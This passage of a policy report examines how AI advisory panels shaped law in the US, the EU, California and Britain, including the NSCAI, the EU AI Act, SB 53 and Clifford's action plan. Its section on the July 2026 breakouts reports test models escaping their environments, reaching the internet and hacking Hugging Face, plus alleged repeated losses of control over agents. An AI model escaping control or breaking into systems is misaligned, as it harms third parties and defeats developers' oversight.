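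The commission's influence on chip subsidies is harder to judge. Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner introduced a subsidy bill in June 2020, three months after the NSCAI called for a national chip strategy and more research funding. Warner had also nominated one of the commissioners, Christopher Darby of In-Q-Tel, according to a member list published by NSCAI staff, so either the commission or the bill's sponsors could have influenced the other. The global chip shortage that began in 2020 gave Congress another reason to act, and manufacturers stood to gain billions of dollars, so some form of subsidy would probably have passed without the commission.

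The commission's own claims also need checking. Rigler told The Batch that the State Department had formed a cyberspace bureau in January 2021 in response to the commission's concerns. But the department had notified Congress of its plan for such a bureau in June 2019, before the commission published its interim report.

Other groups claim credit for the same laws. The Office of Rep. Seth Moulton's *Future of Defense Taskforce Implementation Report* (2023) lists measures in the 2022 NDAA that correspond to a House task force's recommendations. These measures include a chief digital recruiting officer to find programmers and computer scientists for the Pentagon, which is close to what the NSCAI wanted for government recruitment. If both groups count this measure as a success, adding their totals together counts it twice.

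The evidence is better for the Joint AI Center and the workforce provisions. Langevin, who helped write the 2021 law, told the hearing that the package came from the commission's March recommendations. Although he supported the commission and had some reason to give it generous credit, he would know where the bill's text came from, and the dates fit. This is good evidence that the commission supplied the proposals, but weaker evidence that the Pentagon would not have made similar changes by itself.

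The digital service academy was much more clearly the commission's own idea. The commissioners wanted an accredited, tuition-free university whose graduates would work for the government for five years. Representative Lori Trahan prepared a bill, and Stephen Lynch, who chaired the other subcommittee at the March 2021 hearing, agreed to co-sponsor it, but it never passed. The academy would have been far easier to credit to the commission than chip subsidies, the largest measure to pass.

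### Success without a crisis

The commission still achieved more than its starting conditions suggested it would, but less than the count of 19 implies. At the March 2021 hearing, Schmidt named four priorities as leadership, talent, hardware and innovation. The main proposal for leadership was the Technology Competitiveness Council, which has not been created. For talent, the commission wanted the academy and immigration reform. Congress enacted neither, though it passed smaller workforce measures. For innovation, the commission wanted up to $40 billion a year for civilian and military AI research combined, and the research computing resource, which got only as far as a pilot. Hardware was the only priority on which the government adopted something close to what the commissioners wanted.

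Tama judged panels by their main recommendations, and by that measure the NSCAI's record is mixed. It did best with small organisational changes that cost little and had few opponents. This fits his point about bland recommendations, although the commissioners also made bold ones, and most of those were not adopted.

The commission's quarterly sets of recommendations help to explain its small successes. The commission divided its work into separate proposals, such as a change to one official's reporting line, and Congress could accept them one at a time. This gave it some of the advantages of a narrow mandate, because an armed services committee could act on recruitment without first forming a view on immigration or patents.

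The NSCAI's connection with Congress also helped. Thornberry had nominated Schmidt, and Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, had nominated Work. The armed services committees wrote the bill the commission wanted to use, and Stefanik had championed the commission's creation. The NSCAI also published early and its members mostly agreed, so it avoided the delays and divisions that Tama associates with panels created by Congress.

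The commission also had support in the executive branch. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari thanks departments and agencies for lending civilian and military staff, and members of Congress and their aides for working closely with the commission. This close contact probably helped the commissioners find out which proposals would be welcome. It also makes it harder to tell whose ideas the recommendations were, because some may have come from the people who later adopted them.

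Rivalry with China may have partly taken the place of the crisis that helps other panels get their recommendations adopted. At a House hearing in February 2021, Schmidt called the threat of Chinese leadership in key technologies "a national crisis". But no single event had made existing policy unpopular, and the warning did not persuade Congress to provide the $32 billion or admit more foreign engineers.

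The best comparison is the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, the cybersecurity panel whose success Tama mentioned. Congress created it at about the same time as the NSCAI, and it too had a broad mandate and drafted its own legislation. Langevin was a member. Congress enacted 25 of the panel's 52 recommendations to legislators in the same 2021 NDAA, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2020). By 2024, about 80 per cent of its original 82 recommendations were in place or nearly so, according to its successor project, CSC 2.0 (2024).

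Two broad congressional commissions therefore got proposals into the same bill with similar methods, though only one was about AI. This suggests that the method and the choice of bill mattered more than the subject. But these are only two cases, and both commissions were advising on threats from foreign rivals in a year when the armed services committees were eager to legislate. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission noted that committees and members of Congress had put another 50 cyber provisions into the bill, so some of its proposals might have been included without its efforts.

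## How expert guidelines became European law

Some of the NSCAI's proposals became law within a year. The AI HLEG published its ethics guidelines in April 2019, but the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) did not follow until June 2024. The Act mentions the guidelines by name, and several of its main articles closely resemble the group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, although the delay would count as a failure under Tama's two-year test.

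The European Commission had appointed the expert group, and with few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU laws. The experts were therefore advising the people who would write the first draft. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then amend each proposal and decide whether to adopt it.

### From a voluntary checklist to a proposal

The Commission did not intend to regulate AI when it set up the group, according to Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had only just taken effect. Smuha writes that officials changed course because the group had pointed out gaps in the law, civil society organisations were demanding compulsory rules, and some companies wanted legal certainty. Officials also had a political reason to act, because in July 2019,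 a few weeks after the group's second report, Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation within her first 100 days as Commission president.

The guidelines' practical checklist also helped make the case for a law. More than 350 organisations tested it in the second half of 2019. In its White Paper of February 2020, the European Commission reported that existing law already reflected several of the seven requirements but did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight in many sectors.

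The White Paper proposed compulsory rules only for high-risk AI, covering training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and robustness, and human oversight. More than 1,250 organisations and individuals commented on it. Before publishing its proposal in April 2021, the Commission compared several options, from a voluntary label to compulsory rules for every AI system. It chose compulsory rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest, so most AI systems would not have to meet the group's requirements.

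### The second report and the complaint of 2020

The group's second report contained 33 recommendations on policy and investment. Their effect is harder to trace than that of the NSCAI's proposals because the European Commission, unlike the Pentagon, did not have to respond to each one. The Commission describes them as a resource for the White Paper and for an updated plan to coordinate national AI policies, a description too vague to show what effect they had.

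Some investment did follow. The White Paper promised a €100 million pilot scheme to buy stakes in companies developing AI, a public-private research partnership, and at least one centre in each member state to help smaller companies adopt AI. But the pilot scheme was due to start in the first quarter of 2020, so officials had probably been planning it for some time.

Two of the group's ethicists, Thomas Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh of the University of Vienna, thought the Commission had mostly ignored the group's detailed proposals. Two months after the White Paper appeared, they complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that officials had written it before the group had finished its work and without its direct input. Members had to read about it in the press. The Commission had passed over a proposal for 720 professorships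 in AI ethics, one for every major European university, and had not mentioned autonomous weapons at all. They concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

They were right about the professorships and the weapons, but their wider complaint was premature. Their favourite proposal in the White Paper was compulsory checks on high-risk AI before sale, and the group's second report had already asked the EU to consider compulsory checks. The Commission may have used some of its experts' ideas even if it treated them badly.

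### Seven requirements in the AI Act

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is part of a product that safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or if its use is on a list of sensitive ones, such as selecting job applicants or detecting exam fraud. The table lists each of the group's requirements beside the closest rule in the Act.

| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Closest provision of the AI Act | Match |
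|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people must be able to monitor, override and stop the system | Close on oversight, weaker on personal autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Close |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: quality and origin of data | Close on data; the GDPR covers privacy |
| Transparency | Article 13: information for organisations that use the system | Partial: does little for the people whom the system affects |
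| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: checks for bias in data | Partial: diverse design teams are voluntary |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | No high-risk requirement; Article 95 on voluntary codes | Weak |
| Accountability | Article 17: quality management, with defined responsibilities | Fairly close |

The law matches the guidelines least closely on wellbeing. *Article 95*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the authorities to help companies and other organisations draw up voluntary codes on subjects such as energy efficiency, inclusive design and the protection of vulnerable people. The codes can also include elements of the ethics guidelines. The guidelines therefore remain voluntary for most AI systems, as they were in 2019.

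Some of the gaps were wider in the Commission's original proposal. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation founded by three members of the AI HLEG, analysed the proposal in *AIA in-depth #3b* and listed human autonomy, privacy, explainability, non-discrimination, and environmental and societal wellbeing as missing. Parliament and the Council later narrowed some of these gaps. Article 10 now mentions discrimination, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk AI.

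The Act mentions the guidelines in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles that explain a law's purpose but create no duties. Under Recital 7, the rules on high-risk AI should take the guidelines into account. Recital 27, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists all seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles". In June 2023, Parliament had voted for an article that would have obliged developers and users of any AI system the Act covered to make their best efforts to follow six of the seven (all but accountability). The negotiators dropped that article from the final text.

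A citation in a law is good evidence that legislators had read the guidelines, but it does not show how much the guidelines changed the law. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted AI principles in May 2019 that also covered transparency, robustness and accountability, so the Commission would probably have chosen similar subjects without an expert group.

Smuha describes the Act as essentially product safety legislation. Companies must check that a high-risk system meets the requirements and put a CE mark on it, much as they do with toys and machinery. The guidelines were not the source of this legal method and gave little help with it. Smuha and colleagues (2021) point out in *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI* that the guidelines discussed only ethical and robust AI, although the expert group had defined trustworthy AI as lawful too.

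### The German scheme of risk levels

Germany's Data Ethics Commission is another possible source of the Act's structure. Its October 2019 opinion proposed regulating algorithmic systems at five levels, according to how likely they were to cause harm and how severe the harm could be. It also recommended putting the scheme into an EU regulation.

| | Data Ethics Commission (2019) | White Paper (2020) | AI Act (2024) |
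|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no risk | Level 1: no special rules | Voluntary label | No new duties |
| Some risk | Level 2: duties such as transparency, with checks after release | Voluntary label | Transparency duties, for example for chatbots |
| Significant risk | Level 3: also approval before use, for example | Compulsory requirements and checks before sale | Compulsory requirements and checks before sale |
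| Serious risk | Level 4: also continuous supervision, for example | As above | As above |
| Unacceptable risk | Level 5: full or partial ban | No list of bans | Prohibited practices |

The Act clearly resembles the German scheme, especially in its top and bottom levels, and the Commission knew of the scheme because the White Paper describes it. But the White Paper cites it, along with a Danish data ethics seal and a Maltese certification system, as a sign that member states might take separate approaches. Four months after the German opinion, the Commission proposed a simple division between high-risk AI and everything else. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh called that division too coarse, so they, as well as the Germans, might have persuaded the Commission to add levels.

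The AI HLEG had also recommended a graded system in its second report, published four months before the German opinion, with several classes of risk, stronger rules for greater risks and a precautionary approach to unacceptable ones. EU law already sorted medical devices into risk classes, and the GDPR required an impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data. The Act also assigns systems to levels mainly by listing their uses, and has no equivalent of continuous supervision at level 4. The Data Ethics Commission may have contributed to the tiers, but the evidence does not show that it was their main source.

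The five-level scheme may have had more influence on the decision to legislate at all. Smuha names gaps in existing protection and the fear of conflicting national rules as the two main motives for the Act. The scheme would have made that fear more realistic, because it came from experts appointed by Germany, the EU's largest member state.

### The return of the red lines

The AI HLEG's members had removed the term "red lines" from their guidelines, but in January 2021 about 60 civil society organisations, led by the network European Digital Rights, revived it by asking the Commission to include red lines in its proposal. The Commission proposed some prohibitions that April, and the final Act contained eight. Those eight covered two of the four subjects that Metzinger and Urs Bergmann had chosen.

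The first was the scoring of citizens. The Commission wanted to ban only public authorities from scoring people, but Parliament and the Council extended the ban to companies. The final ban was therefore broader than the group's draft, which had mainly concerned governments. However, it applies only where a score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life.

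The second was the automatic identification of people by their faces. The Act bans the police from doing this in real time in public places, except to find certain victims, prevent terrorist attacks and other serious threats, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. Parliament had voted for a ban without exceptions, but national governments insisted on keeping the technology available to the police.

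The Act contains no bans on the other two subjects. Chatbots must normally disclose that they are machines, in line with the group's draft. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons because it excludes military uses. Parliament also added bans missing from Metzinger and Bergmann's list, including one on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Supporters of a ban in Parliament needed only a majority, rather than the consensus the group had sought, although they then had to bargain with governments.

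### Rules for general-purpose models

The expert group had little influence on the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on these models. Parliament and the Council added one, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

Smuha attributes the addition of rules for general-purpose AI mainly to the spread of generative AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT made the subject urgent, but national governments had been discussing such rules earlier that year, and the position they adopted on 6 December 2022 included some. Parliament added its own in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy then resisted binding obligations, partly to protect European developers, before negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023.

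Under the compromise, all developers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Those whose models could pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. These extra duties are the closest the Act comes to rules for frontier AI. The AI HLEG's final guidelines gave legislators little help in writing them, because the group had cut its explanation of what might go wrong with very capable AI.

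### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were supposed to start applying on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), part of a wider effort to simplify EU law. Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, and the regulation was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline.

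The rules for listed uses such as recruitment now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. As of early December 2026, more than seven and a half years after the guidelines came out, no company has to comply with Articles 9 to 17, which contain most of what the Act took from the guidelines. The original prohibitions and the rules for general-purpose models already apply.

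The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. It also makes some lasting changes. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that this understanding is sufficient. A narrower definition of "safety component" removes some systems from the high-risk category, such as those that only improve convenience or efficiency. Machinery is exempt from direct application of the Act, but the Commission can add AI requirements to the separate machinery law.

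PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* quotes Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, as calling the added ban on apps that create fake nude images of real people a key part of Parliament's mandate. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. Like the NDAA in the United States, the Omnibus was a good legislative vehicle for a new safety measure, because almost everyone wanted to settle the delay before August.

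The legal scholar Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only bought time. Most of the requirements did survive, but companies have at least another year before they must meet them, and opponents have more time to seek further cuts.

Some of the pressure for simplification also came from expert advice. In October 2024 the leaders of the member states called for action on two reports about the European economy, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, wrote one, and Mario Draghi, another former Italian prime minister, wrote the other at the Commission's request. Draghi's report examined how Europe could become more competitive and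 treated the burden of EU technology rules as part of the problem. The Commission, which had earlier asked advisers how to make AI trustworthy, thus changed the law partly in response to later advice on how to help companies grow.

The standards are still late. Companies that follow them are presumed to comply with the Act, so many will want to wait for them. The Commission asked for them by April 2025 and then by August 2025, and Europe's standards bodies missed both deadlines. European Parliament Research reports that the first, on quality management, came out in October 2026 and that the others are still in development. If the others are not ready well before December 2027, the main argument for the first delay will also support a second.

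## Reviews ordered by governments ready to act: California and Britain

In both California and Britain, the executive already meant to act and wanted advice it could use quickly. California passed a safety law for frontier AI within a year of its governor asking a panel for advice. The British government accepted nearly all of Matt Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for economic growth, on the day it came out. The European Union, by comparison, took more than five years to get from the AI HLEG's guidelines to the AI Act.

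### The bill Newsom vetoed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They would also have needed a way to switch those models off. The bill would also have required outside audits and incident reports, protected whistleblowers and created a state board to oversee frontier models.

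Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) notes that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security", and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a risky setting. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, replied in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that Newsom had given up the country's most promising chance of responsible guardrails.

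Newsom announced the expert group together with his veto of SB 1047, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who runs the Carnegie Endowment. Li had argued against the bill in Fortune that August.

### What the working group proposed

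The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and issued its final report on 17 June. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) describes the report as a set of principles for "evidence-based" legislation, drawn from case studies of other industries. The group did not endorse any particular bill.

The argument of Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, starts from the fact that AI companies know far more about their models than governments or the public do. Tobacco companies once had a similar advantage and kept evidence of harm to themselves. The report's answer is "trust but verify", meaning that companies can go on developing models but must disclose enough for outsiders to check what they say. Its main proposals were:

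- more transparency about how developers obtain data and how they test and secure their models
- legal protection for whistleblowers
- a system for reporting incidents after a model's release
- evaluation by outsiders, with legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith
- thresholds that fit the purpose of each rule and that officials can update

None of these would make a company liable for harm or require it to build an off switch. Bommasani and colleagues considered computing power the most attractive measure of a model's cost for setting thresholds, but thought lawmakers should usually combine it with other measures, such as evidence of risk.

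### From the report to SB 53

Wiener already had a smaller bill before the legislature, SB 53, which would protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. On 9 July 2025, three weeks after the final report, he added transparency duties for the largest AI companies. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* attributes the new provisions to the working group's recommendations and repeats the group's phrase "trust, but verify". The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

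The table matches the panel's proposals with the law, most of which is in California's Business and Professions Code.

| Proposal | Section | What the law requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 22757.12 | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Data sources (a separate law covers some of these) and most effects after release |
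| Whistleblower protection | Labor Code 1107 to 1107.2 | No retaliation against staff who report catastrophic risks; an anonymous channel at large developers | Contractors, and most employees whose job is not safety |
| Incident reporting | 22757.13 | Developers report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Most incidents without injury, death or a catastrophic risk |
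| Outside evaluation | 22757.12 | Large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Any duty to use them; legal protection for independent researchers |
| Thresholds | 22757.11 and 22757.14 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the fullest duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue; an annual review of the definitions | Any test based on what a model can do |

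The biggest gap is outside evaluation, since a company can comply with the final law by saying that nobody outside it examined the model. Earlier proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some AI, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, but the law includes neither.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments also narrowed the group of people who qualify for whistleblower protection. The law mainly protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a danger has less protection, although nobody knows in advance who will see a problem.

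When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he complained that it looked only at the largest models, yet SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a test of the company's revenue. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies may become dangerous and need further legislation. Since Newsom signed a bill with the feature he had criticised, the size threshold was probably not his main reason for the veto. SB 53's lighter duties and lack of special liability rules better explain his change of mind.

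### Whether the panel changed the outcome

There is direct evidence that the report affected the bill. The law's findings cite the report as one of the sources for the risks the law addresses, and Wiener expanded the bill soon after the report appeared, in the direction it had recommended. The case also fits Tama's finding that executive panels with narrow mandates do better.

But most of the ideas were older than the panel. SB 1047 had already contained safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and CalCompute. The California Legislature's (2025) analysis of SB 53 lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as sponsors, and the first two had also sponsored SB 1047. Leading developers had been promising to publish safety frameworks since an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, so a law requiring this was bound to be less controversial than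 some alternatives.

Wiener also had a good reason to credit the panel. He needed Newsom, who had vetoed his last bill, to sign this one, and Newsom would have found it awkward to reject recommendations from experts he had chosen. Wiener's praise is therefore weaker evidence than the dates.

The panel most likely gave political cover for a compromise that was already forming, but this was useful because Wiener and Newsom could otherwise have spent years after the veto arguing about how much of SB 1047 to keep. The report gave them a version that both could accept, which is close to what Tama means by a focal point. It also made transparency the centre of the bill, though it is easy to imagine a transparency bill without the panel.

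The report's authority did not protect every proposal. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill and that its authors traded away safety and liability provisions. The panel had finished its work by then, and companies could lobby for changes to individual clauses while supporting the report's general principles.

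### The July 2026 breakouts

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and a serious incident that July showed its limits. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. None of these incidents triggered the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

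One likely reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI system that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone can fall outside both. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Wiener describes the narrower law as a mistake.

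OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but in August became the first major developer to ask for a stronger version. As Constantin explains, OpenAI wanted the law to cover models in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It defined those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would have covered the Hugging Face attack but not every way a model can escape control.

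State officials meanwhile used older laws. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. If Bonta wins, the state will have achieved through a general law against dangerous conduct what it could not achieve through its special law on frontier AI.

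Outside evaluation has also partly returned. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September, more than a year after the panel recommended outside evaluation. SB 813 sets criteria for approving independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and then bars anyone not on it from auditing compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both, while a software trade association warned that California was creating its own auditing regime before national and international standards were ready. The two laws regulate auditors but do not require frontier developers to hire them.

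They were among many AI bills that year. Others covered employers, advertisers, online platforms and health care (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026).

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could still pre-empt California's law by passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were looking for another chance to pre-empt state laws by November. They failed to get pre-emption language into that year's National Defense Authorization Act.

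President Trump then tried executive action. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also threatened states that have "onerous" AI laws with the loss of some federal broadband money. The Justice Department set up the task force in January, and in March the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would override some state laws but leave states their powers over matters such as child protection and zoning (Wilson Center, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, 2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which conflicting federal rules would displace a law like Colorado's AI Act.

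The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had sued the NSCAI over its closed meetings, argues that neither the president nor the trade commission can cancel a state law. By the end of November these efforts had produced no federal statute and no court ruling in the administration's favour, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

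Pressure can still change state law without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May with a weaker law while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were challenging the original in court. But legislators had already postponed the original once, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that other states were increasingly passing AI laws six months after Trump's warning.

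Congress has considered several ways to settle the matter:

- A House draft in June would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That would probably have suspended much of SB 53. A safety group told Roll Call, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
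- The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July with Lori Trahan as a cosponsor, would set national rules on transparency, independent audits and incident reporting (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). States could not add new duties for developers in those three areas.
- A Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws while giving companies a duty of care and letting the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports.

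The FRONTIER Act covers three subjects that the Californian panel also chose, and on audits it would go further than SB 53. On 19 November Trahan called for changing the bill to "floor preemption", which would let states keep rules more protective than the federal ones. The House will have a Democratic majority from January, but Trump can veto whatever Congress passes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards lighter rules. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed none of these proposals, and SB 53 remains in force.

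### Clifford's plan for Britain

Keir Starmer's government took office in July 2024 and promised to make economic growth its first mission. Within days it asked Clifford for an AI plan, which it published the following January. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* calls for Britain to invest in computing power, data and skilled people, push hard for organisations to adopt AI, and become "an AI maker, not an AI taker" by building national champions.

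Clifford's 50 recommendations include a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity by 2030, a National Data Library and "AI growth zones", where data centres would get planning permission and electricity more easily. In the UK government's response, Starmer wrote that "this race is speeding up" and that he was happy to take the recommendations forward. According to Wiggin's *AI Opportunities Action Plan is published*, ministers agreed to 47 of the 50 and either partly agreed to the other three or were already consulting on them.

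This was much more than the limited adoption that Tama's research would predict for a broad review without a crisis. Clifford had advantages that an American commission lacks. Starmer had a large majority in Parliament and could carry out many of the recommendations without a new law, so it hardly mattered that Clifford, as sole author, brought no cross-party support. The government had also wanted a growth plan from the start. The 94 per cent acceptance rate shows how closely Clifford's advice fitted the government's wishes, but is much weaker evidence that he changed them.

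### The official progress figures

On 29 January 2026, a year after the plan, ministers reported that they had met their commitments on 38 of the 50 actions (UK government, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*). The UK government's infographic, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), lists five growth zones and £68 billion of investment pledged since January 2025. It also reports that computing capacity for AI grew from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs in a year. The target is 420 by 2030. An exaFLOP here is a billion billion calculations a second.

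These figures need some care. Pledges can fall through or take years to become working data centres. Most of the new computing capacity appears to come from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened in July 2025. The previous Conservative government funded it in 2023, so it is hardly a result of the plan. The government also assessed its own performance, on a dashboard built by the prime minister's data science team, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*.

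Outside auditors can be stricter. When the Wilson Center checked the 103 recommendations in the Trump administration's AI plan after a year, it found a completed public output for seven and partial progress on 54. It also found that agencies did best where publishing a document was enough. The American and British plans are too different to compare directly, but a similar audit would be a useful test of Britain's 38.

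Progress was slower on regulation, where the government had met only half of the recommendations, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). It was still working with regulators on "sandboxes", where companies can test products under supervision with some rules relaxed. The trade association techUK welcomed the update but wanted the government to shift its focus to delivery. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had meanwhile lowered expectations, saying that Britain shouldn't try to outrun the United States or China on computing power.

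### When the reviewer becomes an adviser

Starmer also appointed Clifford as his adviser on AI opportunities. Most commissions have to find someone inside government to champion their recommendations, but Clifford could do that himself. He could explain vague recommendations to officials and go to the prime minister if a department was slow to act.

However, the arrangement makes it harder to tell outside advice from government policy, because the same person helps to produce both. An adviser who wrote the plan is badly placed to tell the prime minister that part of it isn't working. A reviewer who hopes for a job in government may also avoid recommendations that ministers would dislike, although there is no evidence that Clifford did so.

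Conflicts of interest also matter more when a reviewer becomes an adviser, because an adviser can influence later decisions in private as well as the published plan. Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in technology start-ups. He left the post in the summer of 2025. His successor as the prime minister's AI adviser, Jade Leung, had a background in safety and came from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models.

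### Safety and copyright

Critics thought the plan gave too little attention to AI's possible harms. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, welcomed some of it but wanted the government to invest in dealing with these harms as well as in AI's opportunities. It was particularly concerned about public services, where people often cannot choose whether an AI system handles their case.

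Clifford's plan addressed safety in its section on regulation, recommending continued support for the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and for companies that check AI systems. It also argued for putting growth first because a country with leading AI companies would have more influence over the technology's "values, safety and governance". That argument is fair if Britain succeeds in building such companies, but otherwise the country will have adopted other people's AI systems without gaining much influence over them. Labour's 2024 manifesto had separately promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, so Clifford could reasonably leave those rules to others.

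The argument about copyright was fiercer. Clifford recommended changing the law on text and data mining, the automated copying that developers use to train models, to make Britain at least as competitive as the EU. The EU allows such copying for commercial purposes unless the copyright owner objects, while British law allowed it without permission only for non-commercial research. The government had opened a consultation in December 2024, favouring a system similar to the EU's.

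Musicians, writers and publishers objected that they would have to find out who was using their work and then opt out, and that the plan treated their rights mainly as an obstacle to AI companies. Ministers replied that the existing law was unclear for both sides, and that they wanted owners to have control and payment and developers to have access. The House of Lords repeatedly voted to make AI companies disclose which works they had used. The data law that Parliament passed in June 2025 left out that duty but required the government to report on copyright and AI. A recommendation that took up a few lines of Clifford's plan caused one of its biggest political fights, probably because the people who stood to lose had little part in writing it.

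### Similar speed, opposite emphasis

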